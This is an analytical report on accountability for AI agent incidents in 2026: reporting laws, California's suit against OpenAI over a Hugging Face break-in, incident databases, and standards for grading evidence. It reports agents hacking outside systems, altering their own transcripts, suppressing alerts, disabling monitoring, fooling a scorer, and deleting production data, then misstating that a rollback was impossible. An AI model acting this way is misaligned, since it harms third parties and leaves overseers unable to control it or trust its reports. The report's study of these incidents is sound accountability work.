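The United States has no accident investigation body for AI. Officials learn about incidents mainly from reports that companies must file by law and from investigations into whether a company broke the law. After the break-in at Hugging Face, California said its reporting law did not cover the incident. Four months later, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in.

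### What companies must report and keep

The main reporting laws for advanced AI are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
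|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same kinds of harm | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Close to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
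| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | An incomplete first report is allowed | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Much the same as California's |
| Publicity | Confidential | Confidential | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary | Yearly reports by the office |
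| Applies from | December 2027 for most systems, after a postponement | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident narrowly. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

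A company can meet California's reporting duty with a single paragraph and no logs. The public won't see that paragraph, because the state will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027, according to the copy of the law on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Nobody could use that information to check a company's account of a particular incident.

The EU rules for high-risk systems do more to preserve evidence. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must investigate any serious incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Six months is much longer than the 30 days that some developers keep transcripts, but general coding agents don't usually count as high-risk, so the rules would probably not cover deletions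 like those at PocketOS and Replit.

SB 53 requires a company that publishes safety documents with redactions to keep the unredacted versions for five years. It doesn't require companies to keep agents' transcripts.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

California's law was in force in July 2026, but the state said the break-in didn't meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

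Only the rule on deception might have applied. Some agents had altered their own transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its staff. But the outside researchers at OpenAI concluded that these agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the scorer may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". A prosecutor would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's reading is therefore reasonable, though a stricter regulator could have argued the opposite.

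It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. The Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. Any duty to report might therefore have depended on the remaining agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act's definition of a serious incident also doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

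The deadline would also have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July.

| Rule | Did it cover the break-in? | Report due, counting from 20 July | Report due, counting from 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | None | None |
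| EU code of practice | Possibly, for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | 2 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | 4 August | 12 July |
| RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 23 July | 30 June |

Even if these laws had applied, a report with a deadline counted from 20 July would have given officials little information beyond OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. A report by 30 June or 2 July could have reached them before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. But on 27 June there was no break-in to report, so only a law that covered near misses would have helped.

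### Attempts to widen the rules

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The proposal would extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

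The new definition of an incident matters more than the extension to unreleased models. The research model's break-in fell outside SB 53 because it did too little damage, not because the model was unreleased; the law's reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI's wording would have covered that break-in and those by Anthropic's models. It would probably not have covered the German wiki incident, in which agents posted thousands of messages but aren't known to have taken anything confidential.

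OpenAI then took a similar request to Congress. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incident reporting among the company's proposals, along with testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation before release. Congress has not passed such a law. A federal duty need not conflict with California's, because SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict.

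California is also considering stronger rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have accepted the original. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

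*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. But it recommends that California make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports that recommendation, since it was the first major test of the law and produced no required report.

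SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which may prove more useful to investigators. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) covers a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. OpenAI says in its framework that it will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to evaluations under a different framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't assess loss of control. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for OpenAI, but an outsider can check this kind of promise without seeing any transcripts.

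### Inquiries into OpenAI

Officials in Congress, at a federal agency and in several states have asked OpenAI about the break-in. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Sam Altman 16 questions and gave him until 1 October to answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, with a deadline of 24 September, asking about previous containment failures, the websites that agents had used to coordinate, and the restrictions on outside investigators. A company isn't legally required to answer a senator's letter. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a single senator usually can't.

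The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents but normally keeps its investigations private. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports at the end of September that the FTC was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists further inquiries by a coalition of state attorneys general and by individual attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. According to the paper, nearly everything known about the incident as of 3 November still came from OpenAI's report, a conference talk by OpenAI staff, the METR and Redwood Research report, and Hugging Face. The official inquiries had therefore added very little to the public record by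 then.

California has gone furthest. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had ordered OpenAI to provide information for a formal investigation. He sued the company about seven weeks later, on 16 November. The department's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

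The suit relies partly on laws that aren't specific to AI. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, and impose civil penalties.

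OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its technical report and the independent report. If other labs have the same problem, it may be hard to prevent, but that doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Bonta's statement that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" is also an allegation that no court has ruled on.

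### Casar's questions to Anthropic

Representative Greg Casar also questioned Anthropic. He wrote to the company on 10 August, after it disclosed three break-ins by its models, and it replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions.

One unanswered question was whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. It could not truthfully have done so, because a fourth had happened in January, which Anthropic disclosed a week after Casar's second letter. Another question was how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment in the past year. That count would have helped show whether the incidents were isolated.

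Casar had also asked about evidence beyond the transcripts. Anthropic replied that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing its package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. Casar objected that he had asked for other evidence because a model could reason itself out of a correct conclusion. Anthropic's re-runs later supported his objection.

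He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and whose job it was to review them. These logs could have shown connections to real systems even if nobody had found the relevant transcripts, as happened with the January incident. They could also show whether Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the tests, could have noticed the problem before July. A search of transcripts can't establish this, because transcripts don't show what the staff were watching.

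Anthropic has since provided some of what Casar wanted. It included the results of its re-runs in its September assessment and released a lightly redacted transcript from Mythos 5. Casar had set a 15 September deadline for full answers, but his letter couldn't compel Anthropic to provide the other transcripts or the network logs.

### How a liability inquiry differs from a safety inquiry

California's suit concerns whether OpenAI broke the law and, if so, what it must do or pay. A safety inquiry looks for every cause that somebody could remove, including those for which nobody is legally to blame.

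Through a lawsuit, California can obtain evidence that OpenAI's invited researchers never saw, because it can demand emails and internal messages and question staff under oath. It could find out who advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, what they knew, and whether anyone objected. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence, which should prevent logs from being deleted automatically.

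OpenAI can claim legal privilege over confidential communications with its lawyers, and probably over CrowdStrike's work for those lawyers, so the state may never see CrowdStrike's analysis. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the original logs should remain available to the state.

Witnesses also have reasons to say little. A lawyer will usually tell an employee to answer only the question asked, and a witness can refuse to answer if the answer might be self-incriminating. Safety investigators need engineers to explain confusing alerts and badly designed procedures, but an engineer who wants to do so may worry that the explanation will sound like an admission.

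Many civil cases settle, with the company paying or changing its practices without admitting the allegations. The public may learn what the company agreed to do, but not what happened. A judge can also order the parties to keep sensitive documents secret. But a legal case can establish facts if the authorities insist on it. Cruise admitted in its criminal case that it had filed a false report about the San Francisco crash. California could similarly make an agreed statement of facts a condition of any settlement with OpenAI.

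Legal action may also discourage companies from publishing what they find. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company should disclose less next time. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of its violations and of failing to give details about dozens of other incidents. Staying silent is therefore a legal risk too, at least when outsiders are likely to discover an incident themselves.

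### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" can mislead these inquiries, because a model has no independent intent and its outputs result from people's decisions. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be liable. Nguyen and Meyer are former chief technologists at US consumer protection agencies, which may explain why they start with the company's conduct.

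The main evidence is a 64-day sequence of events drawn from OpenAI's own disclosures, from the first internal warning on 26 May to 29 July. Despite the warnings in May and June and the security incident of 5 July, OpenAI made only partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. It didn't shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after it confirmed their role. On 29 July it found one version still running.

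This sequence shows that OpenAI had several chances to intervene, which is easy to miss in a story about agents escaping. Nguyen and colleagues go further and write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. That is true in the sense that OpenAI could have switched off the tests, but it is less convincing as a claim about running the tests safely, because agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart.

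Alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as their developers intend, want to know why the agents behaved as they did. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented this break-in, but the models would still have had the same tendencies. The setting can't be the whole explanation, because some models in Anthropic's simulated exercise took severely harmful actions far more often than others. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly answer that people also decided how to train those models, but finding out which training decisions mattered requires studying the models' behaviour.

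The choice of approach affects which evidence an investigator requests.

| Event | Evidence about the models | Evidence about management |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use a message board | Transcripts; re-runs without the board | Who received the warnings in May and June, and what they did |
| Tests resume on 7 July | What the agents did after the repairs | Who approved the restart, and what they had been told |
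| Agents attack Hugging Face | Reasoning about the scorer; what training had rewarded | Who chose the safeguards, and what risks staff had discussed |
| Research models run until 23 July | Whether the misconduct continued | Who could order a shutdown, and why it took three days |

The outside inquiry at OpenAI collected mostly evidence about the models' behaviour because its terms excluded the company's safeguards and response. Nguyen and colleagues are right that official inquiries should not repeat this limit. They also warn that asking why a model behaved as it did helps a company present the incident as new and unexpected. That may happen, but evidence about behaviour can also support a case against the company. To prove that the break-in was foreseeable, California will probably need to show that OpenAI knew its models tended to cheat, evade controls or attack other systems. The state's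 complaint already describes models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors. Earlier transcripts and test results could show how common this behaviour was, and internal messages could show which managers knew about it before the tests resumed.

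## Incident databases and standards for stating a finding

California's lawsuit may take years to establish anything about the Hugging Face break-in. People who need a record sooner often turn to incident databases. These databases collect information in different ways, which helps explain their errors.

### How an account becomes an entry

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how human editors write the database's entries. An editor saves a source, such as a news story or court filing, as a "report" and then looks for an existing entry on the same event. If there is none, the editor creates one unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The new entry has a date, a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. Later reports on the event go under the same entry.

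The database's editors record allegations without ruling on them, but they should match their wording to the evidence. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim rests on a source's word or a pending lawsuit. They can state an event directly if the company admits it, but the claim remains alleged if the company settles without admitting anything.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated monitor. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model then writes a title, summary and labels from three articles, which the system picks by outlet ranking. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

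METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a much smaller list of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In June it had 44 entries. METR took 18 from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's reports on new models and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The Replit and PocketOS deletions are therefore not on the list. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it published and is not evidence that its agents behave worse than others.

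METR grades how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this, and Claude Opus 4.7 refines the scores. Seven entries come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, so the model helped grade its own conduct. METR publishes its scoring rules, prompts and scores, which lets others repeat the grading with a different model.

### Data loss at Replit and PocketOS

Both deletions looked permanent at first, and in both cases the customer had the data back within about two days.

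| Entry | What it contains about the loss | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, Replit | "Loss of Production Data" in the title; "significant data loss" in the text | The rollback worked by the next day |
| OECD, Replit | "Permanent data loss" | The same |
| AI Incident Database, PocketOS | Railway "helped recover data" | Correct |
| OECD, PocketOS | "Significant data loss", with no mention of recovery | Railway recovered the data |

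The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, on Replit, mentions that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, but a reader could easily conclude from the title that the data was never recovered. The correction is in one of the entry's five linked reports, by The Register, which quotes Lemkin's post that the rollback had worked.

OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* is wrong about the loss. The Register's early coverage already reported the recovery, so the error can't be excused by the timing of the news, but the three articles that the model summarised may have left the recovery out. The entry also repeats the mistaken claim that the agent faked data to cover up the deletion.

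The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes the recovery at PocketOS accurately, but the OECD entry does not. The OECD entry also lists PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, under "Real estate", probably because the model misread the word "rental".

### How the databases correct themselves

Editors at the AI Incident Database can add reports, rewrite a description and attach dated notes, and each entry links to its history. Atherton and McGregor advise changing the description when new information alters the essential event or harm, a standard that would justify editing the Replit entry. If later reporting leaves no evidence that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the entry.

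The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604*, has 12 linked reports and six numbered notes, the last of which records a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published on 25 September. But the linked reports don't include OpenAI's technical report or the one by METR and Redwood Research. The description still follows OpenAI's July account, in which the agents obtained test solutions, and leaves out the later finding that most of the agents wanted to fool the scorer.

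The OECD's system writes a summary when it adds an event, and the method has no step for rewriting it, so an error in the first coverage can stay there indefinitely. The system attaches new articles to the event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, which may be why the monitor has two entries on the German wiki.

METR adds cases as it finds them. It also states on its page that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their transcripts. Agents at OpenAI altered their own transcripts the following month, so anyone who quotes that statement should give its date.

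None of these collections can show how common incidents are. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies and English-language news are probably overrepresented, and that merging duplicate records can change a company's total even when no new incident has occurred. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data as a measure of media coverage, which is a sounder use of them.

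### Counting apparent scheming on X

Many incidents never reach the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, looked for them in screenshots and shared chat links posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users didn't intend. Their total covers much more than scheming, because they also counted behaviour that was only covert or only unintended, such as an agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop.

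| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means the post has clear evidence and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation, though the evidence may be partial or its credibility in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

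The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the quick check rose by a factor of 1.7, and general complaints about AI by 1.3. Growing public discussion of the subject therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. But the count depends on four things:

incidents counted = agent sessions × rate of misconduct × share posted with evidence × share the classifier accepts

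If people used agents 2.5 times as much and became twice as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise fivefold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Several new agents, including OpenClaw, came out during the study, so heavier use probably explains part of the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes without knowing how many sessions passed without trouble, a number only the companies have. The study is good evidence that people posted many more persuasive-looking examples, but weak evidence that agents became more likely to misbehave.

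Classifier errors could also inflate the total. In a test on 52 posts, the classifier's agreement with the human scores was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895. A constant error rate would not explain the growth in reports, however, because false reports would have risen only as fast as the posts, by a factor of 1.7.

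### Fabricated and partial transcripts

The researchers told the classifier to reject jokes, scams and advertising, to judge whether the evidence was plausible, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. These rules probably removed many crude fakes, but they can't identify a well-edited screenshot. The human reviewers in the 52-post test saw only the same posts, so they had no further evidence to check. The researchers argue that shared chat links can't be faked. A link is better evidence than a screenshot, but it may not show instructions the user gave elsewhere, such as in the account's settings.

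Partial transcripts could count as incidents, since a score of 5 allows them. In one case the post contained no transcript, only what appeared to be an email exchange with a security expert. The researchers suggest contacting the people who posted as a further check. Even asking a random sample of 100 of them for the full session would give a rough idea of how many cases the evidence supports.

Several of their examples also rest partly on confessions. One agent "admitted" to a bias towards keeping control, and another said it had faked a repair so that its user would stop being angry. As the Replit case showed, a model may write such things because the user's question prompts them. A logged action, such as an agent raising its own permissions in a file, is much better evidence.

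The highest score, 8, went to MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute it to the agent's own strategy, not malicious prompting, and cite the instructions the operator released. But those instructions don't include the operator's messages to the agent, so it's still unclear who initiated the attack.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with early attempts to teach apes language, which suffered from researcher bias and a lack of rigour. It recommends relying less on anecdotes and using control conditions. A suitable control here would be to give the classifier transcripts of agents that had made ordinary mistakes and count how many it scored at 5 or more.

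### Standards for stating conclusions

The AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its titles for both the PocketOS deletion, which Railway confirmed, and the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI admitted. It also uses the word for claims with a single source, so readers can't tell from the word how strong the evidence is. Other fields have more precise ways to state a conclusion.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) standardises what a report should cover. The OECD says it started with 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29, seven of which are mandatory, including a description of the incident. If companies and regulators all used the framework, investigators could compare cases and see at once which details were missing. But a complete form can still contain errors. The OECD's monitor already fills in some of these fields, and in one of them it wrongly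 classified the PocketOS incident as a real estate case.

Some classification schemes also grade how certain each label is. Sidhu and colleagues describe one for the causes of AI failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential". Such a grade would suit the PocketOS entry, where a machine-generated label gives the AI as the main cause although Crane, Railway and outside critics disagree about how to divide the blame.

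Intelligence agencies distinguish the likelihood that a claim is true from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. A US directive on analytic standards defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

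Shambaugh estimated a 75% likelihood that the agent had attacked him without direction. He did not include a statement of confidence, which would have noted that he had only public traces as evidence. Anthropic gave a confidence level but no likelihood when it attributed the espionage campaign to China.

Courts require stronger proof when more is at stake. In most civil cases, the party making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators could apply the same idea to the recommendations in an incident report. A company can reasonably narrow an agent's permissions because of a fault that is only probable, but it should have much stronger evidence before dismissing an engineer.

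Investigators shouldn't copy the way courts handle missing evidence. A court has to decide for one side, so the side with the burden of proof loses if the records are gone. If California lost its suit, that would mean the state had not proved its case, not that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. An investigator can leave the question open and name the record that would answer it.

Intelligence analysts also have a method for weighing rival explanations. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well, such as an agent's apology, doesn't help the analyst choose between them. In a 2018 experiment, David Mandel and colleagues found that training analysts in the full procedure did not make their judgments more accurate. The list of explanations is still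 worth publishing, because readers can then see whether the investigator overlooked any.

### Three graded findings on PocketOS

The following findings use the US likelihood terms and the public evidence on the PocketOS deletion.

> **An authenticated request to Railway's API deleted PocketOS's production volume on 24 April 2026.** This is almost certain, and confidence is high because the two companies have separate records. Crane showed the session log and Railway's deletion record on a recorded call, and Railway separately confirmed that its API accepted and carried out the request. The alternatives considered were a fault at Railway, which neither company reported, and a deletion through its dashboard, which could have been undone for 48 hours. The full server entry, with its exact time and network address, is missing. The finding would change if that entry showed a different request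 or volume.

This finding doesn't establish who or what decided to send the request. Railway's records can't show that, so any claim about it needs separate evidence and a lower grade.

> **The agent chose to delete the volume without anyone asking it to.** This is likely, but confidence is low because Crane is the only source for what he asked the agent to do, and he chose which parts of the session log to show. Alternatively, somebody may have asked the agent to delete a test volume and it picked the wrong one, or somebody may have told it to fix the problem by any means. The complete transcript, the approval settings and any records held by Cursor or Anthropic are missing. A complete transcript with no such instruction would raise both the likelihood and the confidence, while evidence of a request to delete a volume would overturn the finding.

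Abdelwahab's matching statement doesn't raise the grade, because it isn't independent of Crane's. Crane's account gains a little support from the risk he took, since Cursor or Anthropic might have been able to contradict him from their own records. The silence that Tom's Hardware noted is weak evidence, because a company may have legal or privacy reasons not to discuss a customer's session.

PC Gamer made the remaining claim, concluding from the agent's confession that the agent "knew that what it was doing went against its own guidelines".

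> **There is not enough evidence to find that the agent knew it was breaking its rules.** No likelihood is given. The only published evidence is the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. That reply is consistent with the agent recognising that a rule applied and going ahead anyway, mistaking the volume for a test copy, or never considering the rules. The reasoning the agent wrote before deleting the volume is missing. If the agent cited the rule there and dismissed it, the claim would become likely. If it described the volume as a test copy, a mistake would be the better explanation.

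Re-running Opus 4.6 from just before the request could show how often it deletes the volume, but not what it recognised in this run. Railway didn't need to settle that question before acting, because the first finding was enough to justify its 48-hour delay on deletions through the API.
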